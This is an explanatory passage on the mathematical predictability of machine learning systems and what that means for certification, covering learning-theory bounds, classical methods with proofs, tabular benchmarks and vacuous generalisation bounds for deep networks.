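# How far machine learning systems can be predicted by mathematics, and what this means for certifying them

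## What a prediction about a learned system has to state

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots, programs that read medical scans and the vision systems of driverless cars are all made this way. Because nobody wrote the rule, nobody can vouch for it line by line. An authority deciding whether to certify a system, meaning to formally accept that it meets the requirements for its use, needs other grounds for expecting it to behave well. Mathematics can supply some of them, but how much it can supply depends on what one wants to predict, and everyday claims such as "99% accurate" or "provably safe" usually leave that out.

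### A classifier for papayas

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the field with a newcomer to an island who has to learn which papayas taste good. In a simplified version with only one measurement, a buyer rates the firmness of each papaya from 0 (mushy) to 10 (rock hard), tastes it, and writes down whether it was tasty. These pairs of measurement and label are the training data. The model is the function that turns a firmness rating into a prediction, which is "tasty" below some threshold and "not tasty" above it. The learning algorithm is the procedure that uses the data to choose the threshold.

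To choose well, the algorithm needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a given threshold does on the data. The obvious loss is the training error, the share of tasted papayas that the model gets wrong. It is awkward to reduce in small steps, because shifting the threshold by a hair usually changes no prediction at all. So practitioners let the model output a probability of "tasty" that falls smoothly as firmness rises, and pick a loss that grows as the true label gets less probability. Two numbers, the model's parameters, then fix where the probability crosses one half and how steeply it falls. Gradient descent starts the parameters somewhere, often at random, works out in which direction the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats:

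θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

In this formula, θₜ stands for the parameters after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. If some threshold separates the tasty fruit from the bad, long training with small enough steps moves the model's threshold to the middle of the gap between them, wherever it started. Deep neural networks, which stack many layers of simple functions and can have billions of parameters, learn by the same kind of update. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs this process can record every weight and every step.

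A low training error is, by itself, little evidence that a model will predict well on new examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a model that memorises every papaya a buyer has tasted and labels all others "not tasty". Its training error is zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty and no two have exactly the same measurements, it mislabels about half of the new ones. This is called overfitting. Because of it, developers test a model on examples the algorithm never saw to estimate the true error, which here is the probability of mislabelling a new papaya.

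Tasting some papayas helps predict what others are like only if the two groups are related. The usual assumption is that training, test and future inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). It fails if a buyer tastes fruit from a single stall and then shops across the whole island, or if the season changes.

### Training, average error and the single answer

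Someone may want to predict how the papaya classifier's training will go, how often the finished model will be wrong, or what it will answer for a particular papaya. The classifier is simple enough to show how much these questions differ.

A short theorem bounds the average error. Suppose some threshold sorts every papaya correctly, and that a strip of firmness values extends from it on each side, just wide enough that a random papaya falls in that strip with probability ε. If the buyer has tasted at least one fruit from each strip, then any threshold that fits the tasted fruit lies in one of the strips, so its error is at most ε. The chance that m random papayas all miss a given strip is (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one strip is at most 2(1 − ε)ᵐ. This drops below any chosen δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For example, 106 papayas are enough for an error of at most 5% with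 99% confidence.

The proof covers any method that finds a fitting threshold, whether or not it uses gradient descent, but it does not establish how many steps the search takes. Knowing how training went does not determine the error either, because the memorising model fits its training data perfectly and is still wrong half the time on new data.

Good answers to the other two questions still don't determine the system's answer on a single input. Suppose the firmest tasty papaya measured 5.9 and the softest bad one 6.1. Thresholds of 5.95 and 6.05 both fit the data and have the same 5% bound, but they give opposite answers for a papaya that measures 6.0.

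Deep networks with similar accuracy can disagree on a large share of cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 models trained for each combination of five medical-imaging datasets and four network designs. Within a combination, the models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and statistical tests could tell almost none of them apart by accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The 50% figure needs some care, because a single dissenting model is enough for an image to count. Also, for one design on breast ultrasound, the tests found no significant difference between models whose accuracies differed by as much as 16%, which suggests that the test set was too small to detect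 much. Even so, for a patient whose image is among those the models disagree on, the diagnosis depends on the random starting weights of the model used.

Some methods output a range of answers and guarantee that the range contains the truth in, say, 90% of cases overall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee this exactly for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

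### Four kinds of claim

Claims about learned systems also differ in what supports them. The table gives an example of each kind of claim for the papaya classifier. A frozen model is one whose parameters no longer change.

| Kind of claim | Example | "For all" ranges over | "With probability" ranges over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | The frozen model with threshold 6.0 answers "tasty" for every firmness below 5.5 | Every input in the stated set | Nothing |
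| Bound that holds with probability 1 − δ | After 106 random papayas the error is at most 5%, with 99% confidence | Every distribution of papayas that some threshold sorts correctly | The draw of the training papayas (the 99%) and of the next papaya (the 5%) |
| Tested average-case prediction | After 106 papayas the error averages about 0.5% | Nothing; experiments show where it holds | Training samples and seeds, averaged together |
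| Estimate from experience | The model got 4 of the last 200 papayas wrong | Nothing | The draw of the 200 papayas, if someone drew them at random |

The worst-case proof is the only one of the four without exceptions, but it covers only the function. It cannot show whether a papaya of firmness 5.2 actually tastes good. Verification is a mathematical proof that a given model meets a specification for every input in a stated set, so it requires a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable. Nobody has written such a specification in terms of pixels for "recognise a pedestrian".

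In the probabilistic bound, the 5% limits the chance of misjudging the next papaya, while the 99% is the chance that the buyer's tasting sample gives a threshold that meets this limit. A buyer with an unlucky sample keeps the bad threshold, so the remaining 1% does not average out with use. Some guarantees combine the chance in the training data and the chance in the test point into a single number. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) explains that, for methods that output ranges, 90% coverage averaged over both is compatible with a substantial chance of a completely unreliable result. In the extreme, nine training sets in ten could give ranges that always contain the truth, and the tenth could give ranges that never do. Someone who deploys one model wants the guarantee for that model, with the training data held fixed.

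Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose the form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ as the realistic target for safety-critical uses. They regard a deterministic guarantee of no failures as infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Their "error" weights each input by its operational profile, the probability of meeting that input in use, so it depends on both the model and its surroundings. Suppose the true boundary is at 5.95 and the frozen threshold is at 6.0. If firmness is spread evenly over the scale, the model misjudges one papaya in 200. At a stall that picks its fruit just as it starts to ripen, half the stock might fall between 5.95 and 6.0, and the same model would misjudge half the fruit. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the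 inputs in use and those in training or testing.

The 0.5% in the third row rests on stronger assumptions, namely that firmness is spread evenly and that training puts the threshold midway between the nearest fruit on either side. The error then averages about 1/(2m), which for 106 papayas is a tenth of the bound. The two figures are compatible because the bound has to hold for awkward distributions, unlucky samples and any threshold that fits the sample, while the average describes a typical case. An experiment has to show that the assumptions behind the average are close enough. Simon and colleagues expect the useful theory of deep learning to be mostly average-case, since deep networks train and generalise better than the classical theory can guarantee.

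A training recipe that does well on average can still occasionally produce a very poor model, so an average is not enough for certification. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, where a seed is the number that fixes a run's pseudo-random choices. For image classifiers, average performance was unrelated to how consistent the results were across seeds, and for models that forecast time series the two were moderately correlated.

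Estimates from experience involve an easily missed choice about which inputs they cover. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. "4 of 200 wrong" is exact for the 200 papayas tested, but as an estimate for the island's papayas it has sampling error and depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

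### Random, or only hard to foresee

Uncertainty has three sources. The first is randomness in training: the starting weights, the order in which the algorithm sees the examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* and found that changing only the starting weights often produced the most disagreement on individual inputs. Such choices matter when they can lead training to different end points. They cannot do so in the papaya problem, but *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same dataset can disagree if training is random and the class of models is not convex (roughly, if mixing two models from the class can give something outside it).

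Numerical nondeterminism is a smaller source of variation. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Parallel hardware can change that order, so the same program with the same seed may give slightly different results. The system's inputs are another source of variation, because they depend on the outside world.

Much of this randomness is gone once training is over. In exact arithmetic, a frozen model that draws no random numbers when it answers is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually do draw random numbers, to choose among possible next words. People who call a neural network "unpredictable" may mean that it gives different answers to the same input on different occasions, or that nobody can tell what it will answer without running it. The papaya classifier is unpredictable in neither sense. A frozen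 image classifier with millions of parameters may be unpredictable only in the second sense, and Simon and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, since its workings are open to inspection.

The remedies differ as well. Fixing the seed would make each diagnosis in the experiment by Lockfisch and colleagues repeatable, but the choice of seed would be just as arbitrary, and fixing it would not help a doctor foresee which patients the model will misdiagnose.

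### No guarantee without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm can do without assumptions altogether, even though the papaya theorem worked for every distribution of fruit. In the version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, for any learning algorithm for a two-label problem and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 over the training sample the algorithm returns a model with an error of at least 1/8. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has verified the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step.

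The proof uses every possible labelling of 2m inputs. The algorithm trains on at most m of these inputs. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both produce the same training data, so the algorithm gives the same answer for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, its error rate on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must give an error that high. The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow from this bound.

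The training examples in this theorem are i.i.d. draws, so the i.i.d. assumption alone does not guarantee that the learner will predict well. The papaya buyer's guarantee also depends on the assumption that one threshold separates the good fruit from the bad. If mushy papayas taste bad too, that assumption is false and the 5% bound no longer holds. With more data, we can still give a weaker guarantee that the model will do nearly as well as the best threshold, however bad that threshold is.

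A related version of this result assumes that all labellings are equally likely and concludes that no algorithm beats guessing. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Real problems have structure, and Simon and colleagues infer that deep learning must succeed by relying on features shared by the many kinds of data it works on. Nobody has fully described those features, so a certifier can't check whether a new application has them. The theorem also limits only what one can promise before seeing the trained model. Once the model is fixed, a buyer with a new i.i.d. sample of papayas can estimate its error without assuming anything about how taste depends on firmness.

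### What a complete claim contains

A claim that someone could check, and that a certifier could rely on, has five parts:

1. The property. "At most 5% of predictions are wrong" is one. "Training converges" and "this papaya gets the answer 'tasty'" are others, with different proofs.
2. The inputs: every firmness below 5.5, the papayas on sale on this island this season, or a list of 200 fruit.
3. The probability, and what it ranges over: training samples, seeds, future inputs or some mixture. For a worst-case proof the entry is "none".
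4. The assumptions, such as i.i.d. draws, correct labels and the existence of a threshold that sorts the fruit, with a note of which ones anyone has tested.
5. The version of the model. "Threshold 6.0, frozen on Monday" is a model, while "whatever this recipe produces" is a family of them. Retraining on Tuesday's papayas makes a new model, and Monday's test results do not carry over to it. If rounding can change an answer, the version includes the hardware and the numerical precision.

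## Choosing a method whose behaviour can be proved in advance

A developer who needs a claim of this kind can choose a method that comes with a proof. Several older methods, most still in daily use, have theorems about how training ends, how many mistakes the model will make, or both. The theorems about training assume little about the data, but those about error always depend on some assumption about it. When these methods fail, it is usually because that assumption does not hold.

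### Least squares and ridge regression

Suppose the papaya buyer wants to predict sugar content, which is a number, from firmness, weight and colour. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the measurements. Least squares chooses the weights θ that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data, and ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² that discourages large weights. If X is the table of measurements, with one row per papaya, and y is the column of sugar readings, the ridge weights are

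θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. For any λ above zero the inverse exists, so there is exactly one answer, and everyone with the same data gets it, up to rounding. No seed or starting point can affect it. Without the penalty, the answer is unique only if no measurement is a weighted sum of the others. A buyer who records weight in both grams and ounces has infinitely many equally good solutions.

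A least-squares fit can be unique and still predict badly. Suppose three papayas have firmness 1, 5 and 9 and sugar readings of 2, 8 and 2, because fruit is sweetest when it is neither mushy nor hard. The least-squares line through these points is flat at 4. Every run on every computer will produce that line, but its prediction is wrong for all three papayas. Bounding the error requires an assumption about how sugar content depends on the measurements. If it is a weighted sum of d measurements plus independent noise of variance σ², the average squared distance between the least-squares fit and the truth, at the measured points, is σ²d/m for m papayas. The three papayas above don't satisfy this assumption, because their sugar content rises and then falls as firmness increases.

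### Convex losses

The classifier in the previous section, which outputs a probability of "tasty", is an example of logistic regression. No formula gives its best parameters, but its loss is convex: a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. A convex loss has no valley other than the deepest one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in the wrong place. If the loss is also smooth and the step size η is small enough, then after t steps

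L(θₜ) − L(θ*) ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2ηt)

where θ* stands for the best parameters and θ₀ for the starting point. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) collects proofs of this and related results.

The formula assumes that best parameters exist, but none do when a threshold separates the tasty fruit from the bad, because making the probability curve steeper always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains, and the parameters grow forever. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of the parameters still converges. It approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example on either side, so the papaya threshold ends up in the middle of the gap. The distance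 to the final direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

A ridge penalty removes this problem, because with it the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. There is then a single best set of parameters, and the gap to the lowest loss shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Suppose each input vector has length at most 1, the penalty is 0.01‖θ‖², the step size is 1 and training starts from zero. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.693, whatever the data, and the gap shrinks by at least 2% per step. A developer can therefore guarantee, before collecting any data, that the gap will be below 0.01 after 210 steps.

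The convergence guarantee would hold even if the labels had been assigned at random, and training would then converge at the guaranteed rate to a model with no predictive value.

Support vector machines use a different convex loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin and rises in a straight line otherwise. They add the same kind of penalty, so the best weights are again unique. Because the loss has a kink, the guaranteed rate is slower than in the formula above. Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries without losing convexity by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so none of these rates carries over to it directly.

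### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, has a guarantee about mistakes instead of loss. It keeps a vector of weights w, starting at zero, and labels each input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. It changes w only when the label is wrong, replacing it with w + yx, where y is the true label.

Suppose every input has length at most R, and some vector v of length 1 separates the two labels with margin γ, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ for every example. In 1962 Novikoff proved that the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which comes down to measuring w in two ways after M mistakes:

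1. Each mistake adds y(v·x) to v·w, and that is at least γ. So v·w ≥ Mγ.
2. Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the algorithm had the label wrong, and the second is at most R². So ‖w‖² ≤ MR².
3. Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes. It does not depend on the number of examples, the number of measurements or the order of the data. It holds even if an opponent picks each example after seeing the current weights.

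The limit on mistakes can be large. For papayas with firmness between 0 and 10, where the firmest good one is at 5.9 and the softest bad one at 6.1, it is about 374,000 (with a constant 1 appended to each input so that the threshold can be nonzero). The theorem also doesn't say when the mistakes will happen, so the hundredth could come after years without one. Nobody knows γ before seeing the data. If no boundary separates the labels, the weights never settle, and the bounds for that case in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) grow with the number of examples.

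Turning a count of mistakes into an error rate for new inputs requires the i.i.d. assumption. Mohri and Rostamizadeh quote a theorem for a model chosen by a fixed rule from those the algorithm produces during training. After T examples, with probability 1 − δ, the model's error is at most the share of mistakes during training plus 6√(ln(2(T+1)/δ)/T). For 100 mistakes in 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound is 7.9%. Almost all of this comes from the second term, which reflects sampling uncertainty.

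### Online learning

Some systems never stop learning, such as a spam filter that may adjust its parameters after every message. Online learning theory covers such systems without assuming that the data come from any distribution. In each round, the learner chooses parameters, then receives a convex loss function and incurs the loss it assigns to those parameters. The theory's guarantees concern regret, which *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) defines as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight.

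*Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, proves that gradient descent with shrinking steps has a regret of at most 3GD√T after T rounds, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed parameter settings and G is the steepest slope of any loss. With G = D = 1, the average regret per round is at most 0.03 after 10,000 rounds and 0.003 after a million.

Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice, which may be poor. If soft papayas taste good in the first half of the year and hard ones in the second half, the best fixed threshold may be wrong about half the fruit, and a learner with zero regret could be wrong just as often. The theorem is also difficult to use for certification because it applies to a procedure that keeps changing its model, so there is no fixed version to test and approve.

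### Nearest neighbours and Gaussian processes

The nearest-neighbour method has no training step that could fail. It stores the examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Cover and Hart proved a bound on its error, which *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) restates. Let R* be the Bayes error, the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same measurements. With two labels and i.i.d. data, the nearest-neighbour error approaches a value no higher than 2R*(1 − R*) as the number of examples grows without limit. If the best possible rule is wrong 5% of the time, the nearest-neighbour method is wrong at most 9.5% of the time in that limit.

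A guarantee that holds eventually can require a very large dataset. For a finite dataset, the proof in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) has to assume that the probability of each label changes gradually as the input changes, and the bound has an extra term proportional to the average distance between a new input and its nearest neighbour. Halving that distance takes about four times as many examples when each input consists of two measurements, and about a million times as many when it consists of twenty.

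Gaussian processes predict numbers and give an error bar for each prediction. The user starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions, usually by choosing a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A formula much like the one for ridge regression then gives the mean and variance of the prediction at any new input. If the true function is a random draw from this prior and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, a 95% interval contains the true value with probability 95% at every input. These are strong assumptions, but as the previous section noted, no method can achieve this for each input without assumptions.

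For a fixed kernel and noise level, the width of the interval depends on where the user took measurements, not on their values, so readings that contradict the prior do not widen it. Users therefore usually tune the kernel to the data, but this optimization is generally not convex, so two runs may produce different kernels.

### Small trees and rule lists

A small decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions that a person can read from top to bottom. A rule list is a tree with a single branch. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

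An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising the training error plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the true minimum is computationally hard in general, so older algorithms add one condition at a time and may miss it. CORELS proved in under a minute that its list was the best possible for the Florida data, but larger problems can be too hard for it to solve.

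A reader can tell from the list what its output will be for any person, more easily than with any other method here. How often that output will be wrong is a statistical question, with a simple answer when the number of candidate rules is finite.

### How many examples a million rules need

Suppose an algorithm picks one rule from a list of N = 1,000,000 rules that someone fixed before seeing the data. How many i.i.d. examples are needed for the chosen rule's training error to be within ε = 0.01 of its true error, with 99% confidence?

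1. Start with a single rule. Its training error on m examples is an average of m independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average misses the true value by more than ε to 2exp(−2mε²).
2. That is not enough for the rule the algorithm picks, because the best-looking of a million rules may owe its place to luck. To be safe, require the estimates for all the rules to be accurate at once.
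3. The chance that at least one of N estimates fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, 2N·exp(−2mε²). This step is the union bound.
4. Set this equal to δ and solve for m, which gives m = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²).
5. For N = 10⁶, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is ln(2 × 10⁸), or 19.11, and the denominator is 0.0002. The result is about 96,000 examples.

For a single rule fixed in advance, the same formula gives about 26,500 examples, so searching through a million rules requires less than four times as much data. Greater precision increases the requirement more sharply, since halving ε quadruples the number of examples.

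The bound applies to rule lists like the one from CORELS. With 100 possible conditions and two possible answers for each, there are about 16 million lists of three rules, so the bound requires about 109,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the margin of error widens to 3.3 percentage points.

A rule may be bad even when the estimate of its error is accurate. If the best of the million rules is wrong 30% of the time, the algorithm will pick one that is wrong at most about 32% of the time, and the developer will know that its error rate is this high. The papaya buyer needed only 106 examples for a 5% error because that proof assumed a perfect threshold exists.

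### Infinite classes and VC dimension

A threshold can be any number, so there are infinitely many thresholds and the union bound is useless. But most thresholds agree on any given sample, and the number of different labellings they can produce matters more than the number of rules. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For papaya thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can give a single papaya either label, but no threshold can label the softer of two papayas bad and the firmer one tasty. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, and for linear rules with d weights and an adjustable threshold it is d + 1.

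A class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways, where e is about 2.718 and m is at least d. For lines in a plane and 1,000 points, that is fewer than 750 million of about 10³⁰¹ conceivable labellings. A longer version of the argument above replaces N with this count. The number of examples needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², for any distribution of i.i.d. data.

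If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. This is true of the models that memorise papayas, since they can fit any labels. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to the VC dimension. For example, a rule that labels x by the sign of sin(ωx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Deep networks have a finite VC dimension, but it is usually so large compared with the training set that the bound guarantees nothing.

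| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, ridge regression | One solution, from a formula; for least squares, an average excess error of σ²d/m | For the solution, a penalty or no redundant measurements; for the error, a linear truth with independent noise | Predicting prices or demand |
| Logistic regression, support vector machines | Training gets within a chosen distance of the lowest loss in a known number of steps | Convex loss with a penalty, inputs of bounded size | Credit scoring, medical risk scores |
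| Perceptron | At most (R/γ)² mistakes | A linear boundary separates the labels with margin γ | Fast learning from streams of data |
| Nearest neighbours | Error at most about twice the lowest possible | i.i.d. data without limit | Finding similar cases |
| Gaussian processes | Intervals with the stated coverage at each input | The truth is a draw from the chosen prior | Small, expensive experiments |
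| Online gradient descent | Regret of at most 3GD√T | Convex losses, bounded slopes and parameters | Spam filtering, predicting clicks |
| Small trees and rule lists | Readable in full; training error close to true error | i.i.d. data, conditions fixed in advance | Decisions that people must be able to check |

### What these methods cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that a model simple enough to read or analyse need not be less accurate, at least for structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure). On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

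Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information per person, so if 1% of the entries are wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. The three-rule list is about equally accurate on the Florida data. The comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because it is a trade secret.

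Readable models and models with theorems also overlap only partly. A support vector machine with a kernel has a unique optimum but can be as hard to read as a neural network. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a separate contribution from each measurement, so a user can see exactly how each one affected a prediction, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes. But it builds those contributions from many small trees, and its training has no guarantee as clean as the one for ridge regression.

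EBMs are the strongest readable competitor in most recent comparisons on tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM came first with 0.9188, just ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two popular methods that combine many decision trees. Without the 16 synthetic datasets, the three are about level. More compact models scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Such averages can hide differences that matter in use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example of two models with the same AUC where, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, one catches 80% of positive cases and the other catches 50%.

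In the medical study *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM performed almost as well as the best opaque model. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the opaque model 0.8440, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the opaque model took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Readable models do worse in the broadest comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that met its standards for realistic i.i.d. prediction tasks, and set up a public leaderboard. One of its measures, "improvability", is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. In 2025 it was 14.4% for tuned and combined EBMs and 30.6% for linear models. By October 2026, according to the leaderboard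 in *TabAbax* (2026), these figures had risen to 20.6% and 33.8%. Nearest neighbours, whose theorem requires few assumptions, came last of 99 methods when run with default settings.

The change is mainly due to the arrival of tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take a user's whole dataset as input and predict without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer Prior Labs, describes one with 220 million parameters. The leading entry in October, Kumo-Tabular, had an improvability of 4.4%, and its rating implies that it would beat the EBM on about 59 datasets in 60.

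Improvability overstates what a buyer would gain, since it compares each method with a winner chosen after the results are known. It also covers only i.i.d. data. When the test cases come from a new hospital or a later year, the ranking of methods can change. Prior Labs found that smaller neural networks, tuned for each dataset, still did best overall on such tests, although its own model matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Even so, Rudin's claim that the choice of method makes little difference on structured data is harder to defend as a general rule than it was in 2018. It clearly still holds for some tasks, including the cardiovascular one.

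There is much less dispute about images, sound and text. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table, and moving a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every input without changing what it shows. A linear rule or a short list of questions about raw pixels therefore cannot reliably recognise what is in a picture. Speech and language pose similar problems. Erickson and colleagues dropped at least 16 datasets of handwritten characters from their benchmark because they considered it outdated to treat such tasks as tables.

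Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would only require developers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Certifiers could ask for this report today, and for a table of patient records it may well be enough to settle the choice of method. For a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, the report would probably show a large gap in accuracy, and the developer would need other evidence to justify using a deep network.

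## Bounding a deep network's error from its training data

A generalisation bound is one candidate for that other evidence. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution, and the bound is a proved upper limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability. Developers can measure the training error, so a limit on the gap also gives them a limit on the error on new data. For deep networks, most such limits are vacuous, meaning that they are too loose to exclude any possible error rate. A limit of 150% is an example, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

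### Why counting parameters gives a useless limit

The bound for a million candidate rules also works for a neural network, because a computer stores parameters with finite precision and the number of possible networks is therefore finite. A network with one million parameters of 32 bits each has N = 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and ln N is about 22.2 million. With m = 50,000 training images and 99% confidence, the permitted gap is

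ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)) ≈ √(22,200,000/100,000) ≈ 14.9

No error rate can exceed 1, so a bound of 14.9 on the gap is useless. Lowering the confidence barely helps, because δ contributes only about 5 to the 22.2 million. Even with one bit per parameter, the bound would be 2.6. To reduce it to 0.1 with 32-bit parameters, the developer would need 1.1 billion images.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network the parameters can describe, including those that memorise the training labels. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and the parameters can store nearly 200 times as much. Perhaps training never produces the memorising networks, in which case a more selective count of the possible networks could exclude them.

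### Networks that fitted random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that training can easily fit a deep network to random labels. They trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Then they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network fitted both sets of labels perfectly. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

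Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images randomly labeled from 1,000 categories.

This rules out a useful bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Such a bound has the same value for both runs, and because it must hold for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points for the real ones too. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail for this reason, as do those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels and is near its maximum of 1 here. Uniform stability, which limits how much one training example can affect the result, does not depend on the labels either.

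Regularisation, meaning penalties and other measures that discourage overfitting, does not explain the difference. Inception did only slightly better with a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped training images (89.05%), and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels with regularisation turned on. AlexNet was an exception, failing to fit random labels once it had a weight penalty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sums up the puzzle as a learning algorithm generalising well without a simple class of models.

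The experiment is not evidence that a network trained on correct labels will do badly. It also does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training produced.

### The limits of uniform convergence

The bounds for finite classes and for VC dimension rely on uniform convergence, which means that for most training sets, the training error is close to the true error for every model in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that, in some settings, such bounds are not useful even when the class is restricted to the models that gradient descent actually produces from real data.

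In their simplest example, a few coordinates of each input reveal its label and a great many others contain only noise. Gradient descent finds a linear classifier with almost no test error, but its weights keep a trace of the noise in each training example. The argument then goes as follows:

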